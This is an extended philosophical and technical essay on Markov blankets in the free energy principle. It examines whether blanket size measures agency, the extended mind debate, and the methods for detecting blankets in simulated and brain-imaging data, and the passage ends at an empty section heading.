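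Volume is even less informative where interactions don't depend on distance. If two people play chess by post, their game has the same variables and dependencies whether they live on the same street or in Lisbon and Oslo. Distance affects how long the letters take, but a blanket around the pair doesn't become a larger self when one player moves abroad.

Counting levels doesn't require locations, but someone has to choose the lowest level to count. *The inner screen model of consciousness* lists five levels: neurons, cortical microcircuits, cortical layers, brain regions and whole-brain networks. It also lists three smaller structures with their own blankets (dendrites, synapses and the surfaces of the cell's internal skeleton). Including them would raise the count to eight for the same brain. Friston's construction has no lowest level, so a complete count would never end.

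*A Matter of Time* proposes a profile of several features instead of a single number, including how measurement and control complement each other in a system and whether the system adjusts its behaviour in anticipation of events. A profile better suits a light cone whose dimensions can vary separately. But these features concern how a system is organised, and researchers couldn't work them out from the size of its blanket.

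### Two controllers in a corridor

Even with an agreed measure of a blanket's size, we could not infer from the size how much control goes with it, as in the earlier case of the two people with identical buttons. In another invented example, two identical controllers in different buildings each have one sensor, one internal variable and one active variable, which sets a heater. Each heater is in the first room of a long corridor of rooms. One building has thick walls, so each room passes on 0.5 of any temperature change to the next room, while the other has thin walls and each room passes on 0.9.

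Suppose each controller warms its own room by one degree, and a fraction r of the warming in each room passes to the next. The effect n rooms further along is then rⁿ degrees. The table shows how many rooms beyond the first are warmed by more than a given threshold.

| Fraction passed on (r) | Rooms with an effect above 0.1 degrees | Rooms with an effect above 0.01 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
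| 0.9 | 21 | 43 |

With a threshold of 0.1 degrees, the controller in the thin-walled building affects seven times as many rooms as the one in the thick-walled building. The number of rooms is ln(0.1) / ln(r), rounded down, and nothing in this formula describes the controller. The threshold is arbitrary, so reach depends partly on the modeller's choice, but no threshold would make the controller in the thick-walled building affect more rooms than the other.

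Reach also depends on sensing, because a controller can't correct an error that it can't detect. Suppose both sensors are ten rooms beyond the heater, and an open window there cools the room by 0.3 degrees. In the building with thin walls, the controller can make up for this by warming the first room by 0.3 / 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.9 degrees. In the other building, it would have to warm the first room by 0.3 / 0.5¹⁰, or about 307 degrees. The controllers still have three variables each and now stretch over the same number of rooms, but only the one in the thin-walled building can control the temperature at the far end.

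A defender of the blanket as a measure could point out that the two blankets differ statistically, because the heater's setting predicts the temperature of distant rooms much better in one building than in the other. A measure of this dependence might well track reach, but it would measure how strongly the controller and the corridor interact through the blanket, not how large the blanket is.

The boulder is the reverse case, since it is large but controls nothing. Friston treats the surfaces of planets as Markov blankets, so he presumably has to accept the surface of a boulder as one too. If the boulder stood in one of the rooms, it would be far larger than either controller by volume, by number of variables at the same level of detail, and perhaps even by levels of nesting. It would also affect the room's temperature by absorbing heat on warm days and releasing it at night. But it would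 pull the room towards its own temperature, whatever that happened to be. After a hot week it would keep the room too warm, whereas a controller would turn its heater off.

### Huygens' pendulums and the non-swimmer

Those who treat blankets as the edges of agents have an answer to the boulder example. Kirchhoff and colleagues base their further condition for organisms on a distinction between "mere" and "adaptive" active inference. Their example of mere active inference is a pair of pendulums like those Christiaan Huygens studied in the seventeenth century.

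Two pendulum clocks hang from a beam that can move slightly. Each pendulum's swing nudges the beam, which nudges the other pendulum, until the two swing in step. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a Markov blanket, since the two pendulums are independent given the beam's motion. If someone held the beam still, they would never synchronise. Once they are in step, an observer who knows the state of one can work out the state of the other. In this very limited sense, each pendulum "infers" the other. But a pendulum only responds to present influences and can't change how it is connected to the world.

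Adaptive active inference requires a generative model with temporal depth, one that covers future states and how they depend on what the system does now. Such a system can compare several courses of action and choose the one with the lowest expected free energy. For example, an animal that can't swim keeps away from the edge of a river even though it has never felt itself drowning. Kirchhoff and colleagues also imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam. If they were adaptive, they would look for beams whose tiny movements showed that other pendulums were there.

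This distinction rules out the boulder and perhaps the two controllers, since a simple thermostat has no model of the future. We could give both controllers the same system for forecasting how quickly a building cools overnight, and let each choose among heating schedules. Their blankets would still match, and their effects would still fade after 3 rooms in one building and 21 in the other.

### Does temporal depth do the measuring?

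Kirchhoff and colleagues' answer is a problem for the proposal that blankets measure agents. On their account, an animal and a pendulum both have blankets, and the animal is autonomous because of the depth of its model. They say that a system with a deeper model is better at considering a range of possible actions. How much of an agent something is apparently depends on how far ahead its model goes, not on the size of its blanket.

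They do try to connect the two, arguing that nested blankets provide the layers of independence a model needs to have depth in time and space, so an organism with more layers can infer the consequences of its actions on larger scales. This is plausible for the brain, which they describe as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the states of the level below. It is less convincing as a general rule, because layers in a physical structure don't have to be layers in a model. A boulder, for example, contains grains, crystals and atoms but has no model of its surroundings at any level.

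But in one of Kirchhoff and colleagues' own examples, the sea squirt, the animal's model gets shallower as its blanket gets larger. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable place to settle, attaches itself, and then digests its own brain. Kirchhoff and colleagues joke that it has achieved the ultimate aim of adaptive active inference, a life so predictable that mere active inference is enough. They don't discuss its size, but the larva of a common species is about a millimetre long and the adult grows to several centimetres.

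Pezzulo and Levin also rely on the depth of models when they compare actual organisms. A bacterium swims in a straight line and turns in a random direction more often when conditions worsen, which requires only a very simple model. Animals with complex brains have models that cover longer periods, and humans can imagine outcomes remote from their present situation. Pezzulo and Levin describe the growth of the light cone as an expansion in how far, and over what periods, organisms model and control their environment, a description that would make sense without any mention of blankets.

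Depth doesn't measure control either. An astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries in advance but can't delay it. How far an agent's control extends depends on what it can foresee, sense and do, and on how well its surroundings transmit the effects of its actions.

### Possati's blanket density

All these proposals assume that a blanket is either present or absent. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, replaces this with a quantity that varies from place to place. His "Markov blanket density" at a point x is

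ρ(x) = 1 − I(I; E | B) / I(I; E).

The I outside the brackets stands for mutual information, which is how much someone learns about one thing by finding out another. Inside the brackets, I, E and B stand for the internal, external and blanket states around the point. The denominator is the information the internal and external states share, and the numerator is what they still share once the blanket is known. The density is 1 if the blanket accounts for everything they share and 0 if it accounts for none of it.

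In the chain of three Gaussian variables used earlier to explain conditional independence, X and Y share about 0.38 bits of information when they correlate at 0.64. B accounts for all of it, so the density is 1. If they correlate at 0.70 instead, they share about 0.49 bits, of which 0.02 remain given B, and the density is about 0.96. This is sensible, because B still screens X from Y almost completely. Real boundaries are likely to leak, so a measure that distinguishes a slight leak from a large one is more useful than a test that both would fail.

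To compute the density from data, Possati draws two spheres around each point, with radii of 0.1 and 0.2 in his simulations. Everything inside the smaller sphere is internal, everything between the two spheres is blanket, and everything beyond the larger one is external. The procedure therefore assigns an inside and an outside to every point, including points in the middle of an organism and points in empty space. If an animal is ten units long, almost all of its body counts as external to any point within it. The density measures how well a shell of the chosen size insulates its contents, which is different from locating the animal's boundary.

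Possati acknowledges much of this. He says the field isn't tied to one agent, and the same location can belong to different blankets depending on the scale and context. He takes no position on whether the density is a real property of space or only a modelling tool. A researcher could perhaps use the density to look for an agent's edge, by varying the radii and searching for closed shells of high density. But that would be an additional method, and the researcher would still need a way to choose among the shells.

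Possati then uses the density to predict how agents move. An agent moves down its free-energy gradient at a speed proportional to 1 − ρ, so it slows as the density rises and stops where the density is 1. He argues that agents tend to move towards regions of low density, which he interprets as regions of stronger coupling with the environment. This tendency holds only under certain conditions. When those conditions aren't met, an agent can fall into an "epistemic trap", lowering its free energy while becoming more isolated. He suggests social anxiety as a possible example.

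On this account, a stronger blanket gives an agent less ability to infer and act, which is almost the opposite of the idea that bigger blankets go with bigger selves. But the argument depends on mistaking a density of 1 for the absence of coupling. In the Gaussian chain, the density is 1 and X and Y still correlate at 0.64 because they are connected through B. The free energy principle also normally assumes a perfect blanket, so if a density of 1 made inference impossible, it would be impossible in the systems the principle was meant to describe.

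When the inside and outside are unrelated, both the numerator and the denominator are zero. Possati adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the formula again gives 1 (which he caps at 0.999 in practice). The same value can therefore mean either that the blanket accounts for all the dependence between inside and outside or that there is no dependence.

His theorem about movement has a similar problem. It assumes that as an agent's free energy falls, so does the total information the inside shares with the outside. The density goes down only if this total falls proportionally faster than the part the blanket doesn't account for. Suppose the total falls from 1 bit to 0.5 and the unexplained part from 0.2 to 0.15. The density drops from 0.8 to 0.7, which Possati would call stronger coupling, although the inside and outside now share half as much information.

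The density would not distinguish the two controllers either. If each room's temperature depends only on that of the room before it, plus independent noise, then every room completely screens off its neighbours from each other. The density would be 1 all along both corridors, whether the heat faded after 3 rooms or 21.

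## Can an agent's blanket extend beyond its body?

Anyone measuring an agent's blanket must first decide where it lies. For a person, it could be the surface of the nervous system, the skin, or some larger boundary that takes in spectacles, clothes or a notebook. Philosophers have argued about the larger boundary since 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, the idea that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes information in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook's entries among Otto's beliefs because they do for him what stored memories do for other people.

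The thesis is about how far Otto extends. Someone who rejects it can agree that the notebook makes Otto far more capable, but will describe the notebook as a tool outside him.

### Hohwy's secluded mind

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argued against the thesis in *The Self-Evidencing Brain* (2016) and *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017). Clark (2017) quotes the argument at length and replies to it in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. Hohwy starts from the free energy principle, which says that a system that persists keeps its free energy low over time. Low free energy amounts to good evidence for the system's own generative model. Hohwy calls such systems "self-evidencing" because they supply evidence for the model they embody by continuing to exist. He identifies the model with the internal states, which can receive evidence only through the blanket.

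Hohwy thinks that a person's sensory states are those of the receptors that register the outside world, the position of the limbs and the condition of the organs. The active states lie mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions about how the limbs will move. In active inference, these predictions serve as motor commands. He places the mind between the sensory and active states. On this view, a person's mind doesn't reach their skin, and it has to infer the condition of their organs just as it infers the state of the outside world.

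Hohwy concludes that the mind is secluded from the world. If a demon produced exactly the signals that a real arm produces, nothing available to the mind would reveal the difference. He adds that the demon would have to change the signals whenever the agent tried to move the arm, so the agent would also be controlling the demon.

The definition of a blanket supports part of this, since the inside has no information about the outside beyond what the blanket provides. But that is true of every blanket. If Otto and his notebook share a blanket, they are together secluded from whatever is beyond it. So we can't use seclusion to determine which blanket is the mind's. Clark accepts that he could not detect a perfect deception, but points out that a person in a simulated world could still count on her fingers and stick notes to her simulated office wall.

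To pick out one blanket, Hohwy must also claim that the relevant agent is the system that best keeps prediction error low on average and over the long run. A hunter with a gun may deal with a tiger very well, but that combination is temporary. But Hohwy applies this rule in two ways. In one passage of the 2016 paper, the system that does best is the nervous system, and in another it is "the traditional, un-extended biological organism". These have different blankets, so even someone who accepts the rule may not know whether the liver is part of the agent.

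### A caterpillar, a pupa and a butterfly

Clark agrees that agents have blankets, but denies that an agent has only one or that its blanket has to stay in the same place. His main example is metamorphosis. A caterpillar crawls, eats leaves and doesn't mate. It then sheds its skin to form a protective shell. Kirchhoff and colleagues, retelling the example, explain that most of the caterpillar's body breaks down into undifferentiated cells inside the shell. The butterfly that emerges flies, looks for nectar and mates.

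If an agent had to keep returning to the same states inside the same blanket, the caterpillar would have ceased to exist in its pupal shell. Clark thinks this is the wrong way to describe an insect that survives by changing form. He identifies the agent with the whole life cycle, a process that builds and rebuilds its own boundaries. He argues that people are similarly "mentally metamorphic". Infants have no use for pens and notebooks, but adults who have learned to use them do much of their thinking with them.

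The butterfly example is convincing about change over time, but it is weaker evidence that a blanket can extend beyond the body, because the blanket could be the insect's own surface at every stage. Blankets alone also don't unite the stages into one agent. Some wasps lay eggs inside caterpillars, and the larvae eat their host from within before they emerge. One thing with a blanket again gives way to another made largely of the same matter, yet we say that the caterpillar died. The wasp and the butterfly differ in descent and development, and we have to know about these before we can say which succession of blankets belongs to one agent.

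Clark expects Hohwy to object that genes fix the caterpillar's changes in advance, while a person comes across a smartphone by accident. Clark answers that humans inherit the ability to learn just as insects inherit metamorphosis. This explains why people take up tools so readily, but it isn't yet a reason to count a tool as part of the person who has learned to use it.

### Inert parts and overlapping agents

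Hohwy also doubts that a notebook plays any role in minimising prediction error. Clark replies that a part needn't do what the whole does. For example, some birds swallow stones that grind food in the gizzard, and these inert stones help keep the bird alive. He also imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images, like photographs. Such an image would predict nothing while stored, but we would still count it as part of the alien's memory. Clark thinks it would be mere prejudice to treat Otto's notebook differently because it is outside the skull.

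Hohwy also objects that the extended mind multiplies agents. When Otto sees his notebook on the table, his mind represents it as a thing in the world. If the notebook is also part of his mind, there seem to be two overlapping agents, one with the notebook outside its boundary and one with it inside. Clark compares the notebook to a pair of spectacles, whose owner remains a single agent while her boundary moves. When she wears them, they help set the limits of the evidence available to her, and when she loses them, they become one more object to look for.

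This answer works for spectacles because she wears them at one time and has lost them at another. But Otto can look at his notebook and remember with it at the same moment. Clark then has to rely on his other answer, that a person already contains many self-evidencing systems, including every cell and gut bacterium, so a few more are not a problem. But Otto with his notebook and Otto without it are both candidates for being Otto, and nobody thinks a gut bacterium is one.

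### The water boatman's bubble

Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of the water boatman, an insect that traps air with tiny hairs on its abdomen and breathes from the bubble underwater. As the insect uses up the oxygen, more enters from the surrounding water, so the bubble could last indefinitely. They conclude that the bubble is part of the insect's Markov blanket, because without it the insect could not minimise its free energy.

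But being necessary for survival is different from being part of a blanket. The insect would also die without the oxygen dissolved in the pond, which refills the bubble, so the same reasoning would make the pond part of its blanket. A state can also belong to the blanket without being vital. A water boatman would survive losing one sensory hair from a leg, even though the hair had carried information from the water to the insect's interior.

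Whether the bubble can form part of a blanket depends on whether it screens anything off. Suppose the oxygen levels in the water, in the bubble, at the openings through which the insect breathes, and in its tissues are jointly Gaussian and form a chain in that order, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. The water and the tissues then correlate at 0.9³, or about 0.73, but their partial correlation given the bubble is zero, so the bubble screens the tissues off from the water.

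The insect's breathing openings could equally well be the blanket, however. If an analyst counts only the tissues as internal, the blanket is at the openings and the bubble is outside it. If the openings are internal too, the bubble is the blanket. If the bubble is also internal, the analyst has to look for the blanket in the water. The insect needs the bubble just as much in all three descriptions.

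A different insect might also take some oxygen into its tissues directly from the water, through its skin. If this raised the correlation between water and tissues to 0.80 and left the other correlations unchanged, their partial correlation given the bubble would be about 0.28. The bubble alone would no longer screen off the tissues from the water, although the insect might still suffocate without it.

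Kirchhoff and colleagues describe the water boatman inconsistently. They introduce it as a system whose internal states include parts of the environment, but then assign the bubble to its blanket. The partition doesn't allow a state to be both internal and part of the blanket. Free energy can't settle where the bubble belongs, because it is a function of the sensory, active and internal states, and we have to know which states these are before we can calculate it. If the bubble is external, the insect keeps its free energy low by holding on to it, much as a person does by staying near a fire on a cold night.

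### Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's criteria

In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, which summarises an argument from their 2019 book, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein share Hohwy's emphasis on the long run but draw the opposite conclusion. The errors an agent has to minimise depend on what kind of organism it is and where it develops. They therefore put the blanket around the whole embodied agent, which can include things the organism makes. In their view, a spider and its web share a blanket because the spider continuously produces and maintains the web.

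*Extended predictive minds* (Facchin, 2021) quotes two criteria for counting an external resource as part of someone's mind. The resource must be poised to play a part in the active inference that keeps surprise low over time. It must also belong to a system that produces and maintains itself through this self-evidencing process.

Otto's notebook appears to satisfy both requirements. If he stopped consulting it, his observations would keep conflicting with his expectations, for instance when he arrived at the wrong address. He also keeps it up to date, which Kirchhoff and Kiverstein regard as part of maintaining the parameters of his model. A stranger's map that he glances at once would fail the requirement about time. A street sign on his daily walk might help him for years, but it would presumably fail the requirement about maintenance, because the council looks after it.

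These results are sensible, but the criteria concern what the notebook does for Otto, not whether it fits the partition. If the notebook is an internal state, nothing external should affect it directly, yet rain can smear the ink and a friend can add an entry while Otto is asleep. A defender would have to treat the exposed pages as sensory states and find something behind them to count as internal. Otto's eyes and hands also still stand between his nervous system and the notebook, so the smaller blanket remains, and the criteria could at most show that there is a larger one as well.

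### A compromise

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, including Friston, accept both blankets in *Multiscale integration* (2019). They hold that a cognitive system has many nested boundaries, each produced by the system's own dynamics, and that none is *the* boundary of cognition. Which one is relevant depends on the level a researcher wants to describe and what they want to explain.

One of their examples is how people respond to a change in temperature. Receptor cells in the skin react, the body shivers, and people add or remove clothes according to custom. Bedouins, for instance, wear robes in the desert for protection from the heat. A researcher studying the receptors could use the blanket of a single cell, while one studying shivering would need a blanket around the whole body, and one studying robes would need a blanket that includes part of the culture.

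Ramstead and colleagues also argue that seclusion at one scale is compatible with integration at the next. A neuron has its own blanket but takes part in the brain's activity, and the brain can likewise take part in the activity of a larger system. They reject Hohwy's view that the generative model is inside the organism. They treat it as a mathematical construct that researchers use to explain the organism's behavior, and hold that the internal states encode only a best guess about the causes of sensation. If that is right, nobody can locate the mind by locating the model.

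The compromise removes the apparent conflict between being secluded and being part of something larger. It leaves Hohwy and Clark's original disagreement where it was, because they disagree about what Otto's mind consists of, not about which boundary is useful. A neurologist may leave out the notebook and a social worker may include it, and both may be right to do so, whatever the truth about Otto's mind. (It is a separate problem whether a boundary that depends on someone's interests can measure anything.)

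### Facchin's objection

Facchin accepts the extended mind thesis but thinks its supporters and opponents should both stop appealing to blankets. For the sake of argument, he grants that blankets are real boundaries of living systems, a claim that Bruineberg and colleagues dispute.

If a blanket is the boundary of an organism, assuming that it is also the boundary of the mind begs the question, since the extended mind thesis claims that a mind can include things outside the organism. Someone could argue that the two boundaries coincide, but then that argument, not the blanket, would refute the thesis. If blankets are instead multiple and nested, we need a criterion for choosing which one is the mind's, and that criterion decides whether minds extend.

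Facchin argues that explanatory interests can't be that criterion, because the thesis is about what minds are made of. A scientist's being interested only in the hippocampus doesn't show that the mind is a hippocampus.

Facchin also objects that a blanket is always the blanket *of* something, so we have to identify the system first. In a 2013 simulation of a primordial soup, Friston first took the eight most densely coupled particles as the internal states, then worked out their blanket. Facchin acknowledges that newer methods try to identify blankets directly from the couplings, but thinks they still yield many nested ones. The members of a blanket also needn't resemble a boundary. In a statistical model of depression, the blanket around a person's mental state might include divorce and unemployment, and Facchin finds it unintelligible that being divorced could be part of the interface between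 a mind and the world.

### Clothes, livers and a missing piece of brain

Hohwy might answer that he does have a criterion, as might Kirchhoff and Kiverstein. They could say that a thing counts if it contributes enough to keeping surprise low over the long run. Facchin replies that Hohwy applies this criterion and gets the opposite result from Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, and that the criterion is wrong anyway. Clothes help to keep a person's temperature near 36.6 °C for most of their life, so the criterion would make clothes part of the mind. But clothes don't process information, which almost any theory of thinking requires. A reviewer objected that nobody wears the same garment for long enough. Facchin responded by imagining a garment that lasts a lifetime, and added that most people have only one liver, which also helps to regulate their temperature.

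The rule also excludes too much. Suppose surgeons remove part of a child's brain after an injury and she lives a long life. The removed region contributed nothing for most of that life, but it was surely part of her mind while it worked. Facchin makes the same point about the synapses that every child loses in normal development.

A defender could restrict the rule to things that store or process information. Clark had already warned that the boundary of an organism's metabolism need not be the boundary of its thinking, so he could accept that a coat lies inside the metabolic boundary but outside the cognitive one. This seems to me the natural repair, but it makes what counts as part of the agent depend on a theory of what thinking is.

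Facchin and Negro make a related criticism in *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, arguing that the machinery of consciousness is probably still in the head. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein reply in *Commentary on “Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness”* and conclude that none of the challenges damages their case. But that dispute is about whether conscious experience extends, and they could be right that it does without showing that blankets decide the question. Facchin (2022), in *There is no “inference within a model”*, has since repeated that blankets are the wrong tool for this debate, whether we regard them as modelling devices or as real boundaries.

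Even extending the blanket to enclose Otto's notebook wouldn't clearly prove supporters of the extended mind right. The notebook would then be an internal state, so the mind would still be entirely inside its blanket. Facchin says that blankets make internalism "vacuously true" in this way.

The table applies three possible rules to three of the disputed objects. It follows Kirchhoff and Kiverstein in applying the long-run rule, since Hohwy would exclude the notebook.

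| Rule for belonging to the mind | Brain region a child later loses | Notebook used for decades | Coat worn for decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is part of the nervous system | Yes | No | No |
| Helps keep surprise low over the long run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handles information while connected to the rest | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who adopts any of these rules can then look for a blanket around whatever the rule includes. A test of conditional independence could rule out a proposed boundary if the states inside and outside it still depend on each other once the boundary's own states are known, as they would for the water boatman with permeable skin. If several boundaries pass, as they do for the ordinary water boatman, choosing between them requires an account of what makes something part of an agent.

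## How are blankets found in data, and how much does the analyst decide?

In the cases of Otto and the water boatman, philosophers start from a proposed boundary and argue about it. Researchers have also written procedures that search for blankets in data on how a system's parts behave. If these procedures worked without guidance, they would partly answer Facchin's complaint that someone has to identify a system before drawing its blanket.

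Once an analyst knows which parts influence which, and which parts count as internal, Pearl's rule determines the blanket. The analyst's decisions therefore matter mostly in working out the influences and choosing the internal parts.

### The primordial soup

Friston used a similar simulated soup in *Life as we know it*, six years before the one described earlier. It also contains 128 subsystems, and it runs for 2,048 seconds. The subsystems attract and repel one another much as the later molecules do, and a further force pulls them all towards the centre. They affect each other's electrochemical states only within a distance of one unit. Friston also prevented a random third of them from influencing others electrochemically.

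He then looked for a blanket in four steps.

1. Record which subsystems influenced which at any time in the last 256 seconds. Enter these influences as 1s in a matrix A, in which each column lists the subsystems that one subsystem affects (its children).
2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The first term picks out a subsystem's children, the second its parents, and the third its children's other parents.
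3. Find the principal eigenvector of B. This gives each subsystem a score, which is high if the subsystem has many links to others with high scores. Count the eight highest scorers as internal.
4. Use B to find every other subsystem linked to those eight. These form the blanket. The ones that external subsystems influence are sensory, and the rest are active.

The eight internal subsystems turned out to be close together, with the blanket around them. Friston mentions 82 external subsystems, which leaves 38 for the blanket. The subsystems that could not influence others had drifted to the edge of the soup.

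The row of seven cells from the discussion of nesting shows how the steps work. Each cell influences only its immediate neighbours, and the eigenvector gives the seven cells scores of 0.38, 0.71, 0.92, 1, 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38. If the analyst asks for one internal cell, it is cell 4, which has the highest score. Its parents and children are cells 3 and 5, whose other parents are cells 2 and 6. These four cells form the blanket, and cells 1 and 7 are external. If the analyst asks for three internal cells, they are cells 3, 4 and 5. The blanket then consists of cells 1, 2, 6 and 7, and no cell is external.

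The procedure would also return a blanket for a row of 101 identical cells, even though such a row has no natural boundary. A high score shows that a cell is central in the network, so the procedure would choose the middle cell, cell 51, as internal.

### What Friston tested

Friston tested his result in two kinds of ways. He first asked whether the electrochemical activity of the internal subsystems could predict the movements of the external ones. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five of the 82 external subsystems gave a stronger result than any in the reversed data, and the best-predicted subsystem was the furthest from the internal ones.

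This is good evidence that the inside and outside are statistically related, as the free energy principle requires. But a blanket must also account for that relation. To test this, Friston would have had to check whether the internal subsystems still helped predict the external ones once he knew the blanket's states.

In the second kind of test, he stopped the sensory, active or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. In each case the cluster broke up, whereas an undamaged one kept its shape for another 512 seconds, so the cluster depends on these interactions. Comparing each case with the same damage to an equal number of external subsystems would be more informative, since disrupting any group of that size in a tightly packed soup might also scatter the cluster.

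Neither test compares the result with a known boundary, because the soup doesn't have one. Friston suggests that a living thing's blanket might be the one with the lowest entropy among the many possible blankets, meaning that its states vary least. He adds that low entropy can't be the only criterion, because a petrified stone also has it.

The length of the time window also matters, because a single encounter counts as a coupling. Suppose two subsystems have a 1% chance of coming within range of each other in any second, independently of other seconds. They then have about a 10% chance of meeting at least once in ten seconds, and about a 92% chance in 256 seconds. A longer window therefore tends to connect more of the soup, and the blanket around the same eight subsystems can only stay the same or grow.

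### Twelve units and three thresholds

Friston could treat influences in the soup as present or absent because he had written the equations with a cut-off at a distance of one. In most data, couplings vary in strength, so the analyst has to decide which ones are too weak to count.

One example is a row of twelve units divided into four triplets, two in each half. Every unit influences every other, with a coupling strength of 0.9 within a triplet, 0.4 between triplets in the same half, and 0.05 between the halves. The analyst counts unit 1 as internal, treats every coupling below some threshold as zero, and applies Pearl's rule.

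| Threshold | Pairs still coupled (of 66) | Blanket of unit 1 | Size of the particle | Units outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | units 2 and 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 30 | units 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 66 | units 2 to 12 | 12 | 0 |

The couplings are the same in every row of the table, but the group that contains unit 1 has three, six or twelve members. Only the last row uses all the couplings, and there the blanket is the trivial one that contains everything else. Unit 1's coupling strengths add up to 3.3. A threshold of 0.2 discards 0.3 of this (9%), and a threshold of 0.5 discards 1.5 (45%).

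Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2021) point out in *Markov blankets in the brain* that a blanket survives if a system loses some of its allowed influences, but a new influence will usually destroy it. An analyst who wrongly deletes a weak coupling may therefore find a blanket that the system doesn't have, while one who wrongly keeps a coupling is more likely to miss a blanket that exists. A high threshold removes more couplings, which makes blankets easier to find, including false ones.

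### Nested blankets in a brain scan

With brain scans, the analyst must first estimate the couplings. *Parcels and particles* uses functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The data come from one person, who watched moving or stationary dots or looked at a fixed point. The 360 scans were taken 3.22 seconds apart, over about 19 minutes.

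Friston and his co-authors proceeded as follows.

1. They found the voxel (a small cube of the image) whose signal varied most and combined it with all the voxels within about 4 mm. They kept the main pattern of variation as a single signal, removed those voxels and repeated the process until they had 1,024 signals.
2. They estimated how each signal affected the rate of change of every other. This gave a matrix with just over a million entries. The model allowed for the way blood flow lags behind neural activity.
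3. They excluded couplings over more than 32 mm. They then deleted both directions of a coupling whenever a model without them was favoured by odds of at least 20 to 1. Nearly 60% of the estimated couplings disappeared.
4. They grouped the signals into particles and retained the slow modes of each blanket, as in Friston's recursive construction. They kept at most eight modes per particle and dropped those that died away within about a second.

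The first round grouped the 1,024 signals into 57 particles. The second grouped 296 states from those particles into five larger particles, and the last grouped 32 states from those five into one.

A particle can consist mostly of blanket states. The first of the 57 particles, which covers the primary visual cortex and nearby areas, has one internal state, 29 active states and 44 sensory states. The analysts had specified one internal state per particle, so the data didn't determine how much of the visual cortex counted as internal. The final particle has eight internal states towards the front of the brain and 24 sensory states towards the back. This particle includes all the signals, so the analysis has no external states for its blanket to screen off.

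*Parcels and particles* compares the results with anatomy. The 57 particles are roughly as large as the areas anatomists distinguish by cell structure, and the five correspond roughly to the lobes. This is encouraging, but regions of similar size can have different borders. Even if the borders matched exactly, it would still be uncertain whether blankets should follow anatomical borders.

Some features of the result also follow partly from the assumptions. Many of the 57 particles include matching regions on both sides of the brain. When the analysts measured distances, they placed one hemisphere over the other, so matching regions counted as neighbours and the 32 mm limit didn't separate them. Anatomy supports this choice, because nerve fibres connect the hemispheres, but it means the symmetry is not an independent discovery. The distance limit also favours compact particles over scattered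 ones.

The paper began as an attempt to develop a practical way to divide up brain images. But the theory, including the uniqueness of the partition, "proved too involved" for a simple procedure, and the paper presents its results as a case study.

### Reading a blanket off the equations of a neuron

For individual neurons, Hipólito and colleagues avoid thresholds by starting from equations that neuroscientists already use, such as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes how a neuron's voltage changes when an experimenter injects a current. They treat the openness of the ion channels as internal, the voltage across the cell membrane as active, the injected current as sensory, and the experimental equipment as external. In these equations, the equipment has no direct effect on the channels, so the blanket follows without estimation.

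The blanket consists of a voltage and a current, not the cell membrane. When another neuron replaces the experimenter, that neuron's voltage becomes the sensory state and its ion channels become external states. The blanket then lies between the channels of the two cells, although the channels are embedded in the membranes.

Even for a single cell, the internal variables depend on which equations the analyst chooses. The version of the Hodgkin–Huxley model that Hipólito and colleagues use has three kinds of channel (sodium, potassium and leakage). The simpler FitzHugh–Nagumo model replaces them with one "recovery" variable, so the same neuron has fewer internal variables. The blanket variables also change with scale. For a column of cortex, they are populations of cells that communicate with other columns.

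With this method, the analyst makes the choices when building the model. Hodgkin–Huxley equations that fit recordings well are good evidence about how currents and voltages interact, but the fit alone doesn't show that the right unit is the neuron rather than one channel or a whole column. Hipólito and colleagues say that choosing a blanket implicitly identifies the simplest element at a given scale, and they take no position on whether blankets literally exist in the brain.

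### Parts whose roles change

These procedures assign each part to a fixed place inside, outside or on the blanket, which is a problem for anything that exchanges matter with its surroundings. When a flame travels along a fuse, each point is unburnt, then burning, then burnt. Friston concluded that a candle flame has no blanket, but Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, argue that it can have one that moves.

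Allowing blankets to move makes it harder to choose among them. Beck and Ramstead point out that every part of a system has some blanket at every moment, so having one isn't enough to make something an object. They add a principle of simplicity, preferring the division that gives the most compact description of the whole system's behaviour.

For a single object, their model has three sets of summary variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the object. Leaving out noise and constant terms, their values at the next moment are

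s′ = A_ss·s + A_sb·b

b′ = A_bs·s + A_bb·b + A_bz·z

z′ = A_zb·b + A_zz·z.

The object and the environment don't appear in each other's equations. Each measured part has a label that can change between time steps, and its measurements depend only on the summary variables for its current label. To switch between environment and object, a part must spend at least one time step in the boundary.

The algorithm starts from a guess and then repeatedly calculates the probability of each label given the summary variables, the summary variables given the labels, and the parameters given both. For each system, Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds of training from at least ten starting points and kept the run with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises unnecessary complexity.

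Suppose the summary variables predict 20 °C for the environment, 300 °C for the boundary and 900 °C for the flame, each with a standard deviation of 100 °C. A point that was in the environment a moment ago now reads 350 °C. If such points stay in the environment 90% of the time and join the boundary 10% of the time, the probability that this one has joined the boundary is about 96%. A reading of 850 °C would be closer to the flame's predicted temperature, but the label can't change directly from environment to flame. The algorithm would have to label the point as boundary for now or revise its earlier label. If the analyst took measurements so rarely that the edge of the flame could pass a point between two of them, this rule would make the algorithm mislabel the point.

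### The four test systems

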